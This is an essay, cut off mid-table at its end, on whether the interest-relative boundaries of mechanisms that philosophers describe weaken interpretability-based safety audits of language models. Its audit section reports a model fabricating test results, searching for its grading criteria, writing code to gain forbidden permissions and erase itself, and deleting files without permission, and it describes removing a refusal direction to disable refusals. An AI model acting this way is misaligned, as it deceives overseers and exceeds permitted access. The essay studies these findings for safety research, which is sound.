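# Whether interest-relative mechanism boundaries undermine interpretability-based safety audits

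## What do interpretability audits claim to find?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the computations inside it. Developers do not write those computations themselves. They design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, and they usually do not know how the finished network arrives at its answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets a practical standard for the field, under which people understand a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

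Companies that build large language models have begun to search them for signs of deception or hidden goals, and to cite the results when they judge how risky a model is. But many philosophers of science have long held that a mechanism has boundaries only relative to what someone wants to explain. If they are right, an auditor who reports a "deception mechanism" has partly chosen its boundaries, and the people deciding about the model may wonder how much to rely on the report.

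### One sentence inside a small network

The basic concepts are easiest to follow on a single task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. It remains a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the one-word answer is easy to score and the names, places and sentence patterns vary in a controlled way.

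GPT-2 small turns each word of the sentence into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through twelve layers, each of which adds something to them. The numbers the network computes are its activations. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can read all of them, but a single activation seldom stands for anything. Early researchers hoped to find neurons that each had one meaning, but Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that a neuron often responds to several kinds of thing. Researchers now mostly look for features, which are patterns across many activations that they take to stand for something, such as a topic or an intention.

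A sparse autoencoder is one tool for finding features. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Its users hope each entry will match one concept, and they name entries by looking at the texts that make them active. These names can mislead. A 2026 survey of these tools on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

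A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect a property they have chosen in advance. For example, a researcher could record GPT-2 small's activations on many sentences in which John is the repeated name and many in which Mary is, then train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The choice of examples matters a good deal. Astral Codex Ten points out that a probe for "cat" trained on texts about pets may miss cats in biology or in metaphor. Because a probe detects a correlation, it can show that information about the repeated name exists at some point in the network without showing that the network uses it.

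To find out what a network uses, researchers change or remove a component and see how the output changes. Wang and colleagues did this mainly with attention heads, the components that carry information from one word's position to another's. GPT-2 small has 144 of them. To knock out a head, they replaced its output with its average output on sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the head's information about which name is which, but keeps information that is constant across the sentences, such as the fact that a name belongs in this position. They then compared the model's scores for "Mary" and "John". In the intact model, the score for "Mary" is higher by 3.56 on average. If knocking out a head shrinks this gap, the head matters for the task.

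They worked backwards from the output in this way and arrived at a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to carry out a given behaviour. Their circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" has already occurred, others use this signal to turn attention away from John, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. When they knocked out every head outside the circuit, the gap between the two names stayed within 0.46 of its original value. This gives the circuit a faithfulness of 87%, where faithfulness is how closely a proposed circuit reproduces the whole network's behaviour.

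When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the name, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads started copying it instead. They included eight of these backup heads in the circuit. A smaller circuit without the backups had a comparable faithfulness score, so they could not have decided whether to include the backups from faithfulness alone. They also searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some for which the difference was nearly as large as the whole effect.

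### What auditors report

A safety audit is an investigation of whether a model has dangerous properties, done to inform a decision about it. Auditors mostly watch what the model does in many invented situations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is the AI company's public account of the tests it ran before releasing these two versions of its model. It argues for looking inside the model as well, because a sufficiently clever model could hide its intentions from tests of behaviour. Anthropic's researchers therefore used a tool that translates activations into plain English, and searched for places where the translation went beyond what the model had written. In one conversation, the model claimed that its new game strategy had won in its test runs. It had no means of running anything, and the translated activations described the passage as a fabrication.

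Such a finding suggests that a particular mechanism is present. Anthropic reported similar findings in its April 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers listed worrying concepts, such as deception, found features that matched them, and flagged the training transcripts on which those features were unusually active. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a computer for the criteria by which its work would be graded. Features for concealment were active while an early version wrote code that gave the model forbidden permissions and then erased itself. But an active feature does not establish that a model has a mechanism for deceiving people. The researchers had to discard groups of transcripts in which a feature was active only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction. By June, in the card for Claude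 Mythos 5, Anthropic was claiming more than that a feature was active. It wrote that its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive.

An auditor may also conclude, from a search that found nothing, that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism. This absence claim is the finding that matters most to a release decision. In a February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described several person-weeks of open-ended work by interpretability researchers. The company thought it likely, though not certain, that this work would have caught misaligned goals that were active in a broad variety of contexts. It did not think the work was likely to catch misalignment that appears only in contexts outside the study. Two months later, in a risk assessment for Mythos Preview, Anthropic stated that it did not believe the model had dangerous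 coherent goals. In the September card, Anthropic makes a more debatable absence claim. It lists ten patterns from the model's internals, including awareness of wrongdoing, and concludes that none of them indicates a significant misalignment concern. All the activations behind that list came from an early snapshot of the model.

Absence is much harder to establish than presence. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the difference for circuits in language models. An experimenter can show that a small set of heads suffices for a task by finding one set that works. Showing that no smaller set suffices means ruling out every smaller set, which took about a thousand interventions for all the single heads of a model and between 100,000 and 300,000 for all the pairs. That search was possible because heads and pairs of heads can be listed, whereas nobody has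 a list of the forms that deception could take inside a network.

Audits also report that changing part of a model changes its behaviour. He and colleagues removed one direction from the activations of each of five models. The models had refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests, and afterwards they refused at most 1.4%. Anthropic ran similar experiments on Mythos Preview, adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model worked. Adding patterns for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, more frequent, while adding patterns for frustration made them less frequent. Anthropic also varied a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" in a session in which the model had searched for passwords. Strengthening the feature reduced the searching because the model refused more often. Weakening it also reduced the searching, and the model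 went about its task by ordinary means. The feature almost certainly affects the model's behaviour, but an auditor who had only the label would have predicted the wrong effect.

### The worry as an argument

In the philosophical literature a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon, and the phenomenon is the behaviour or capacity that an investigator sets out to explain. The mechanism boundary is the line between what counts as part of the mechanism and what counts as its surroundings. To call that boundary interest-relative is to say that it depends on which phenomenon, purpose or level of detail the investigator has chosen. The case against interpretability audits then goes like this:

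1. Where a mechanism ends depends on the phenomenon that the investigator has chosen to explain.
2. Safety audits that look inside models rest on claims about mechanisms.
3. Claims that depend on the investigator's choice cannot show that a system is safe.
4. So such audits carry no safety weight.

The philosopher Carl Craver made the best-known case for premise 1, writing about brains. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and expect different decompositions to be useful for controlling outputs, understanding generalisation and detecting deception. But much of the field talks as if there were one true decomposition. Sharkey and colleagues, for instance, ask how best to carve a network "at its joints".

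Studies of GPT-2 small give premise 1 some support. Wang and colleagues needed 26 heads to explain how the model picks the name that completes a sentence. In the same model, He and colleagues needed three heads for a different goal. They wanted the smallest set whose outputs at the last word, when replaced with those from a different sentence, make the model prefer that sentence's answer more than 90% of the time. The two counts are compatible because they answer different questions. Wang and colleagues also left the network's blocks of ordinary neurons out of their circuit, although the model cannot do the task when all the blocks after the first layer are removed. What counts as doing the task also depends on the scoring rule. GPT-2 small is right 99.3% of the time if it only has to rate "Mary" above "John", while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7%,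 presumably because it requires the model to rate "Mary" above every other word.

Accepting premise 1 would require showing that the boundary moves with the question even for an investigator who has all the evidence. Otherwise, the differences might only reflect imperfect searches. Results in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) can be read either way. In one set of tests on the name task, a circuit found on sentences with the two names in one order scored 0.87 on that order and 0.54 on the reverse, which looks like two phenomena grouped as one. But the circuit found on the reversed sentences scored at least 0.93 on both orders, which looks more like a single mechanism that the first search captured poorly. Rejecting the premise would require a decomposition that remains the best explanation whatever one asks about the network.

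Kästner and Crook give an argument for premise 2 in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. Nobody can test a system on every possible input, so they infer that safety also requires knowing how its components work together. Their example is CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing had not revealed this problem, and researchers explained it when they found neurons inside CLIP that respond both to images and to written words. Kästner and Crook also hold that what counts as opaque in a system depends on someone's interests, but they do not see this as a threat to safety. They therefore accept something close to premises 1 and 2 without drawing the sceptical conclusion.

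A real audit fits premise 2 if removing every sentence about mechanisms would change its verdict. It is unclear whether this is true of the Opus 4.6 report, because Anthropic also relied on behavioural tests, monitoring, and trials of its audit methods against deliberately misaligned models. Some tools that read activations also don't produce claims about mechanisms. Anthropic calls one of its activation-to-text translators "non-mechanistic" and warns that its output may include made-up details. An auditor could also check a probe against known cases and use it as a warning signal without saying where the mechanism behind the signal begins or ends.

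Premise 3 most needs unpacking, because a claim can depend on the investigator's choice in more than one way. In the finding about refusal, the investigators chose to study refusal, chose the harmful requests and set the threshold at stopping more than 90% of refusals, but they did not choose whether a given model would meet it. A critic of premise 3 would have to show that the investigator's choice generally determines only the question a safety-relevant finding answers, and that the decision about the model depends on that question. A defender would have to show that reasonable choices lead to opposite verdicts on the same model, and that nothing about the decision favours one choice over another.

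Even if we accept all three premises, the conclusion does not quite follow. A finding that fails to show a system is safe can still justify somewhat more confidence that it is, and Anthropic's "likely, though not certain" requires only that. To reach step 4, the sceptic needs a stronger version of premise 3, in which claims that depend on a choice should not change anyone's confidence at all. That version is harder to defend for some reports than for others. If removing one direction stops a model from refusing, its refusals are fragile wherever one draws the boundary of the refusal mechanism. The sceptic has a stronger case against claims that something is absent, because an auditor who defines deception too narrowly can search without making a mistake and still miss what matters.

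## Why would a mechanism's boundary depend on who is asking?

The sceptic's first premise, that a mechanism's boundary depends on the phenomenon someone has chosen to explain, comes from the philosophy of biology and neuroscience. It is easiest to judge in those fields, using examples such as hearts, worms and diseases. The philosophers behind it are called new mechanists because they think many scientists organise their work around a search for mechanisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, a 2000 paper by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver became a focal point for many of them.

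New mechanists agree that a mechanism is always a mechanism for something. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, illustrate this with a roundworm that backs up when someone touches its head. The mechanism for backing up includes certain neurons and muscles and excludes whatever in the worm contributes nothing to backing up. In their view, there is no mechanism of the worm or of its nervous system. They treat a stopped clock the same way. To count its parts, we first imagine the clock running and then ask which pieces matter to its running.

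*Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* works through the usual example, the heart. The ancient physician Galen thought that the heart moved clean blood past waste-carrying blood, which then got rid of its waste at the lungs, so he focused on the wall between the heart's two sides and took it for a filter. William Harvey compared the heart to a pump, so he focused on the muscles. Neither had any reason to include the heart's colour or the heat it gives off in the mechanism, because these features, though real, don't contribute to filtering or pumping.

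The example is a little unfair as evidence for interest-relativity, because Galen was wrong. The wall does not filter blood, and Harvey's advantage was a better theory. A cleaner case keeps the facts fixed. A doctor with a stethoscope may want to explain the heart sounds she hears. That mechanism includes the closing valves and, arguably, the chest wall that carries the sound to her stethoscope. Someone explaining how blood circulates would include the valves but not the chest wall. The two explanations draw different boundaries, though neither is mistaken.

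### Boyd's hope for mechanisms

Most people could accept that much relativity, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to use mechanisms to discover the divisions in nature itself. The philosopher Richard Boyd hoped for roughly this.

Boyd wanted to defend the view that biology has natural kinds, categories that exist in nature whether or not anyone finds them convenient. Gold is the standard example of a natural kind. Living things are harder to classify because no list of properties fits every member of a category. De Canson points out in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* that a horse with three legs is still a horse. If the boundary of "horse" is unclear, perhaps people decide which animals fall inside it. According to Onishi and Serpico (2021) in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, Boyd found this worry in Ian Hacking's work and developed his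 account in response. He proposed that the properties of a natural kind occur together because an underlying mechanism, which he called homeostatic, keeps producing them together. Individual members can vary, but we can still make predictions about them because the same mechanism is at work in each.

De Canson applies the idea to multiple sclerosis. Immune cells called T cells attack myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, and attract other immune cells that do more damage. Plaques form and nerve signals weaken. This mechanism explains why patients lose vision (plaque on the optic nerve), why lesions appear on their scans, why many improve on drugs that dampen the immune system, and why they tend to get worse over time. She concludes that two people have the same disease if the same mechanism underlies both their illnesses. On her view, such similarities exist before anyone looks for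 them.

If she is right, researchers can use mechanisms to settle disputes about classification. Researchers who discover two mechanisms behind schizophrenia should split it into two disorders, and researchers who discover one mechanism behind major and minor depression should merge them. But this works only if there is a fact about when two mechanisms are of the same kind and where each one stops. In 2009 Craver argued that no such fact is independent of human purposes. Onishi and Serpico divide his argument into three problems.

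### Craver's three problems

Many factors influence what a mechanism does, and something has to determine which are components and which are surroundings. For example, a neurologist explaining why a patient with multiple sclerosis lost their sight has to include the plaque on the optic nerve in the mechanism, but can treat the immune system as an outside cause of the plaque. A pharmacologist explaining why an immune-dampening drug helps has to include the T cells.

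Craver and colleagues note that mechanisms often cross the body's own borders, so those borders don't settle where a mechanism ends. A signal between neurons takes at least two cells, and the mechanism that erodes a riverbank belongs to no single object. Craver concluded that without purposes there is "no principle for dividing the organism into working parts".

Another problem is how abstractly to describe a mechanism. No two patients with multiple sclerosis have damage to exactly the same nerve fibres. Described in full detail, every patient has a different mechanism and so a different disease, and we can't use a disease with only one patient to make predictions about anyone else. If we say only that "immune cells damage nerves", we can't distinguish multiple sclerosis from several other diseases. Craver argued that we can't solve this by keeping whatever details make a difference, because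 any difference we can detect makes a difference to something. If we dismiss a difference as too small, we are judging what matters to us.

Franklin-Hall (2016) makes a similar complaint with a different argument in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*. She argues that, for any phenomenon, an enormous range of models meets the new mechanists' core conditions for an explanation. So an instruction to "describe the mechanism" does little to settle which model to give.

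The remaining problem arises when causes and clusters of properties do not match one to one. People catch HIV through sex or shared syringes, among other ways, and end up with the same infection and cluster of symptoms. In late-stage syphilis, by contrast, one infection can lead to quite different illnesses depending on circumstances. How many kinds there are depends on which link in the causal chain we focus on. Someone running a needle exchange has good reason to sort HIV cases by route of infection, while a doctor choosing a treatment may not need that distinction.

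De Canson classifies diseases by what underlies an illness throughout its course, not by what started it, so she counts lung cancer and coronary heart disease as two diseases even when smoking causes both. This is sensible if we want to explain symptoms, test results and responses to treatment. An anti-smoking campaign has a different purpose, for which "illnesses caused by smoking" is a useful category. To insist that this category is only a useful heading and not a disease, De Canson would need a reason for preferring the underlying cause that doesn't come from what medicine is for, and it is hard to see where she would get one.

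The three problems aren't equally serious. A mismatch between causes and clusters disappears once people say which link they are classifying by. The abstraction problem is harder to remove, because every description leaves something out, whether or not it mentions mechanisms.

### If functions depend on perspective, do levels?

Mechanisms can also go wrong. During a heart attack the heart pumps badly, and we call this a malfunction because we think a heart ought to pump. Philosophers disagree about where the "ought" comes from.

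Some philosophers use history to explain what a part ought to do. On their view, pumping is the heart's function because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. One problem, according to *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, is that two physically identical systems could then have different functions if they had different pasts. That is awkward for mechanists, who want to explain what a system does by how its parts are organised now. Others appeal to goals that any organism has, such as staying alive, but this seems to assume the "ought" it was meant to explain.

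How one settles this affects what counts as a mechanism. In *The Functional Sense of Mechanism*, Garson holds that mechanisms serve functions, so there are no mechanisms for pathology, only disrupted mechanisms. By his definition, de Canson's mechanism of multiple sclerosis doesn't count as a mechanism, and the two could disagree about this even if they agreed on all the facts about the T cells and plaques involved.

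Function perspectivalists, Craver among them, do not look to nature for a standard of what a part ought to do. The heart has many effects, and on their view we call one of them its function because of what we want to explain. Robert Cummins made an early version of this argument in 1975. He thought pumping stands out when we ask how the circulatory system moves food, oxygen and waste around the body. Somebody with a different question could single out a different effect.

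Craver has also defended the reality of levels. A mechanism is at one level, its components are at the level below, and their components are lower still. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that he cannot combine this realism with his perspectivalism about functions. Giving a component a function means picking out what acts on it and what it acts on. Craver and William Bechtel maintain that causes and effects are always on the same level, since a whole cannot act on its own parts, so whatever interacts in the explanation must share a level. Grouping the interacting things into one larger thing gives the level above, and taking each of them apart gives the level below. The levels therefore depend on which function somebody chose, and with a different function, the same two things could end up on different levels.

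Someone might object that we can identify a mechanism's parts before asking what they do. In a grandfather clock, the gears, weights and chains seem obvious even to a person who has no idea what a clock is for. The paper replies that we could equally divide the clock into left and right halves, or into wood and metal. Gears seem the natural answer because we are already thinking of something that works by moving. I think this reply has limits, because a gear turns in one piece whoever is looking. But a person using the clock as a doorstop would care about the weight of the cabinet and have no reason to list the gears.

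The brain provides a real example. In synaptic firing, one neuron releases a chemical and a second neuron responds. The two neurons interact, so they are on the same level. In ephaptic coupling, a group of neurons produces an electromagnetic field that changes how an individual neuron fires. The field depends on the whole group, so it is a level above the neurons that generate it. But it also acts on an individual neuron, so it must be on the same level as that neuron.

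Suppose that the second neuron of a synapse belongs to a group whose field acts on the first neuron. Someone explaining synaptic firing will put both neurons on one level, while someone explaining ephaptic coupling will put the first neuron on the level of the field and the second one below it.

There is experimental evidence for ephaptic coupling. In 2019 Chiang and colleagues cut through slices of hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, so that no synapse could carry a signal across the cut. Slow waves of activity still crossed the cut, and a computer model showed how the electric field could explain this. Researchers still dispute whether such coupling matters in a healthy brain. A philosopher who believes in natural functions can use that doubt to argue that synaptic firing is the neurons' proper function and ephaptic coupling a side effect. Craver can't make this argument,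 because he denies that any function is more proper than another.

The paper also puts the belief in real levels into a formula. For any thing *x*, let F(*x*) contain everything that a chain of part–whole relations connects to *x*, and let [*x*] contain everything that a chain of causal interactions connects to *x*. In a given region of space and time, real levels then require

F(*x*) ∩ [*x*] = ∅ for every *x*.

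The condition is that nothing interacts, even indirectly, with its own parts or with a whole to which it belongs. This is much stricter than it sounds, because a neuron that helps to generate a field and also responds to that field violates it. But this problem doesn't seem to come from anyone's perspective, since it would arise even for an investigator with only one question. A mechanist might reply that the neuron contributes to the field at one moment and responds to it later, and Craver and colleagues do treat feedback as a sequence in time.

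Even if the argument succeeds, only the arrangement into levels depends on the question being asked. The field changes the neuron's firing whichever explanation we want, and a group of neurons keeps the same members. The paper's two authors disagree about what to do next. One accepts a thinner realism about causes and parts, and the other would rather give up perspectivalism and look again for natural functions.

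### What experiments can settle once the phenomenon is fixed

Craver thinks that if everyone agrees on what to explain, experiments can show what belongs to the mechanism. In 2007 he proposed a test called mutual manipulability. Under this test, a part of the system is a component of the mechanism if changing the part changes the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon changes the part.

An experimenter can silence a touch-sensitive neuron in the roundworm and see whether the worm still backs up, then tap the worm's head and see whether the neuron fires. If silencing the neuron stops the worm backing up and tapping the head makes the neuron fire, the neuron is a component. If neither happens, it isn't, and if only one happens, the test is inconclusive. The boundary still depends partly on who is asking, because Craver applies the test only under conditions relevant to the request for explanation.

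Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, attribute the test's popularity partly to its fit with how life scientists experiment. But critics think that the test makes no sense as Craver stated it. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, restate an objection that they and Alexander Gebharter have pressed for about a decade. Craver's test borrows the philosopher James Woodward's notion of an ideal intervention. To show that A affects B, we must change A so that any effect on B goes through A. But the worm's backing up consists of what its neurons and muscles do. Nobody can change the whole movement first and then wait for the change to reach the parts, so the second half of the test asks for an impossible experiment. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, sums up the complaint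 by saying that Craver uses a theory of causation to spell out a relation that he says is not causal.

In a blog post, *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argues that something must be wrong with the critique, because scientists perform such experiments all the time. In the comments he compares the situation to pushing a shopping cart. The groceries move too, and it would be odd to look for separate causal paths to the cart and the groceries. Piccinini is surely right that the experiments tell scientists something, but this doesn't show that Craver described them correctly. Piccinini himself thinks the description needs refining. In his version, the experimenter changes the input to the mechanism and then observes the effect on a component.

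Craver and colleagues now take much the same line. They treat the phenomenon as a process that runs from an input, the tap on the head, to an output, the backward movement. To show that a neuron is a component, an experimenter does three things:

- taps the head while blocking the neuron, and finds that the worm no longer backs up normally;
- stimulates the neuron directly, and finds that the worm backs up without a tap;
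- taps the head, and finds that the neuron becomes active as the worm backs up.

None of these experiments requires a whole to act on its own part. Each changes something earlier in the process and observes something later.

The neuron's activity must also be of the same kind, and in overlapping ranges, in all the experiments. Otherwise the test can give the wrong result. For example, brushing the worm's head makes a neuron fire faster, and forcing the neuron to fire extremely fast can kill the neuron. An experimenter who ignored the difference in rates might conclude that the neuron's firing is part of a mechanism by which brushing kills neurons, even though no amount of brushing does. When all the conditions hold, the neuron lies causally between input and output, and according to Craver and colleagues, that is what it means to be a component.

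The test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism misses some components, as its proponents admit. If one of a person's kidneys is removed, the other usually makes up for it, so the experiment wrongly suggests that the missing kidney did nothing. A bicycle won't go without its bottom bracket, the fitting in which the pedal axle turns, but there is no way to make the bicycle go by stimulating the bracket.

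Baumgartner and Casini have two main complaints about the new version. First, if a component is just a link in a causal chain, then explaining something by its components is just causal explanation, but Craver had promised a separate kind of explanation. Second, the new test never shows that something isn't a component, even if that thing fails it. In 2007 Craver used his original test to exclude changes in blood flow, which accompany mental tasks on brain scans but aren't part of how people perform them.

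They prefer their own theory, in which a whole and its components are so tightly coupled that every intervention on the whole also changes some component. On this theory, constitution best explains why nobody can break the coupling. Piccinini objects that the theory requires separate causal paths to the whole and to the part, which the shopping cart lacks.

Whether we call the relation causal matters little to the question of boundaries. If an experimenter blocks the neuron, the worm either backs up or doesn't, regardless of anyone's interests. The lack of a way to exclude components matters more, because an experimenter who can only add components to a list never learns when the list is complete.

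The bottom bracket shows that the mechanism's outer edge is also uncertain. Craver and colleagues count the bracket as a component because it takes part in an event between the pedalling and the moving. But the tyres' grip on the road seems to qualify on the same grounds, and if it does, the road may too. A bicycle designer would stop at the tyres, while someone investigating skids would include the road. So even with the phenomenon fixed, Craver's boundary problem remains for parts near the edge, though experiments can establish that many other parts are components.

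### Doing without mechanisms

Other philosophers have tried to defend natural kinds by relying less on mechanisms, or not at all. Muhammad Ali Khalidi, whose 2018 proposal Onishi and Serpico examine, identifies natural kinds with highly connected points in a network of causes. Gold is a natural kind, for example, because its atomic number, together with a mass number that makes the atom stable, gives rise to many of its other properties. This account doesn't require anyone to say where a mechanism ends. Khalidi proposed it to cover chemical elements, which Boyd's mechanisms fit badly, rather than to answer Craver.

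Onishi and Serpico argue that Khalidi's account still faces Craver's problems, because someone has to choose how to draw the network. Suppose a property Q₁ produces an effect when it occurs with either Q₂ or Q₃. We can draw this as one point, "Q₁ with either Q₂ or Q₃", or as two points, "Q₁ with Q₂" and "Q₁ with Q₃". We can also draw Q₁ alone and treat the others as background conditions. The drawings describe the same causes but contain different numbers of points, and on Khalidi's account the points are the kinds. Taken literally, his rules would let us count gold at two slightly different temperatures as two natural kinds. He could add a rule against this, but then the number of kinds in nature would depend on a drawing convention.

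Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, drops mechanisms from his account of natural kinds. He argues that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for the way scientists classify things, and that we wanted them for the stability they provide. His model is a group of five friends. If you see three of them at the mall, the other two are probably there too. Some properties also occur together, so that finding a few is a good sign of the rest. Slater thinks this is enough for a natural kind, whatever the cause.

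Onishi and Serpico have a good counterexample to Slater's view. In 2013 biologists reported tiny interlocking gears on the legs of a young planthopper, a jumping insect, which keep the legs in time when it jumps. It was reasonable to expect the same gears in other young planthoppers, since nothing so intricate turns up by accident. But the gears were not in the cluster of properties already known to occur together, so the stability of that cluster gave no reason to expect them. The expectation depended on a shared underlying cause, which Slater had left out. His account also still depends on human interests, because a cluster has to remain stable under various hypothetical circumstances, and he lets the field of inquiry decide which ones count.

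Franklin-Hall (2014), in *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, accepts that interests play a part and asks how much they matter in a given case. Scientists' categories reflect what they want to predict and explain, and she argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if those categories matched natural kinds that had nothing to do with us. But natural kinds can't just be whatever serves our aims. If people's only aim were to pick out three particular ceiling fans and a geranium, those four objects would form a natural kind, which is absurd.

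Franklin-Hall's solution is to define a natural kind as a category that serves us well and would also serve most inquirers whose aims and abilities differed somewhat from ours. Whether such categories exist depends on the world, and she gives two reasons to think they do. First, properties tend to cluster, so people interested in different properties often arrive at the same groups. Second, some things figure in many different explanations. Neurons help explain very different behaviour in snails and seals, so scientists with quite different questions would still need the category.

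Her account also allows for mistaken classifications. Doctors once believed that childlessness gave women delusions, insomnia and shortness of breath, and some concluded that hysteria was a natural kind of disease. They had the facts wrong, so the category would have been mistaken whatever their interests were.

Franklin-Hall concedes that we decide how different the other inquirers may be, so her natural kinds are only partly objective. She writes about kinds, not boundaries, but the idea carries over fairly easily. If investigators with different questions about the same system keep drawing the boundary in the same place, its location depends less on any one of them. The heart's muscles are likely to appear in explanations of blood pressure, exercise and heart attacks, while the chest wall appears in few explanations besides the doctor's.

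### Relative to interests, but not unreal

Onishi and Serpico conclude that human interests will be part of any satisfactory account of natural kinds. Nature doesn't supply a classification independent of what we want it for. This doesn't imply that the categories are unreal, because the world determines which classifications serve the purposes people choose. Sorting HIV cases by route of infection helps with prevention because the virus does travel by those routes, whereas sorting them by star sign wouldn't help. Onishi and Serpico call this view pluralism, meaning that several classifications can be correct for different purposes, and they distinguish it from a relativism that accepts any classification.

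Onishi and Serpico do not think this makes all such categories equal. In Japan, Echizen crabs and Matsuba crabs differ greatly in taste and price, but they belong to the same species, and the names indicate only where the crabs came ashore. People there sometimes say the distinction isn't real, even though they know the crabs come from different places. Onishi and Serpico suggest these people mean that the distinction serves a very particular purpose, whereas biologists' species categories serve many.

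A mechanism boundary can be wrong about the causes, or it can be right about them but unhelpful for a particular purpose. Galen's filter got the causes wrong and would have been wrong for any purpose. The boundary that includes the chest wall gets the causes right, but a surgeon would learn little from it about why a patient's heart was pumping badly.

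## Is a choice of question the same problem as many answers to one question?

A surgeon and a doctor with a stethoscope can draw different boundaries around the heart's mechanism without disagreeing, because they are explaining different things. It would be more worrying if two surgeons asked the same question, studied the same evidence, and reached explanations that could not both be true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination* (2009) gives the example of a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The shopper can't have bought six oranges, but could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. The question "how many oranges?" has one true answer, but the evidence doesn't determine it. This is non-identifiability, in which incompatible explanations fit all the chosen evidence equally well. If one person asks how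 many oranges the shopper bought and another asks how much the shopper spent, they also get different answers, but those answers don't conflict.

In research on GPT-2 small, the 26-head and three-head circuits for the name task differ because the researchers had different goals, so they are an example of interest-relativity. Wang and colleagues faced a different problem when they had to decide whether to include the backup heads. The question stayed the same, but the faithfulness score gave no basis for choosing between two answers.

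If two auditors report different boundaries for a "deception mechanism", they may have asked different questions, or they may have asked the same question and have evidence that cannot settle it. The sceptic's argument against audits relies only on the first possibility. The second, non-identifiability, would be a problem even if every mechanism had a single true boundary, because auditors would still have to find it.

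### What the investigator chooses

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose a framework that helps separate the two problems. Their title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and, because of faulty statistics, found brain regions that seemed to track social emotions. Méloux and colleagues think interpretability has similar faults, since its methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

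They treat an explanation as a simpler model that stands in for the network. An investigator defines an explanatory task by choosing three things:

- the queries that the explanation should answer, and how much each one counts. A query might be what the network outputs on ordinary sentences, or what it would output if someone forced one head to take a particular value;
- the explanations that are admissible, such as circuits made of attention heads;
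- the measure of error, which scores the gap between the answer an explanation gives and the true one.

The error of an explanation *e* is then

L(*e*) = the average, over all queries *q*, of D(true answer to *q*, answer to *q* according to *e*),

where D is the measure of error. The best explanation is the one with the lowest L. If exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest error, the task is identifiable.

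The investigator's interests affect all three choices. The two teams that studied the name task chose different queries. One knocked out the heads outside its circuit, and the other replaced the outputs of a few heads. Both admitted only sets of heads as explanations. The measure of error includes a rule for what counts as getting the name right. Interests also affect an earlier choice, because the investigator first picks the inputs that make up the behaviour.

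Méloux and colleagues accept that no such task is correct for every purpose, and that their framework does not prevent an investigator from choosing a task on which a favoured explanation does best. They ask investigators to report their choices so that readers can see which parts of a result are assumptions.

Once the investigator has made the choices, a circuit's errors are a matter of fact. The network determines whether a circuit correctly predicts the output after a certain head is removed, and whether several circuits tie for the best result. Even a philosopher who thinks that a network implements one true algorithm needs evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

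### Two pathways and three perfect circuits

Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. Its input, X, is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X, and the output, Y, is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Y therefore always equals X, and either component alone would be enough to produce it.

The four possible circuits are A alone, B alone, both, and neither. To test a circuit, we set every component outside it to 0 and see how often the output is wrong. Suppose first that the only query is what the network outputs on ordinary inputs. If we keep only A, B is 0 and Y equals A, which equals X, so the error is 0. The same is true if we keep only B. Keeping both changes nothing, so the error is again 0. If we keep neither, Y is always 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1, so the error is *p*. Three circuits tie for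 the lowest error, so the task is not identifiable.

Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works. Here that rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B}. We can't choose between those two without treating identical components differently, because swapping A and B would leave the network exactly the same.

We can do better by adding queries about single components. This table gives the output after each change, first in the real network and then according to each circuit:

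| Change | Real network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
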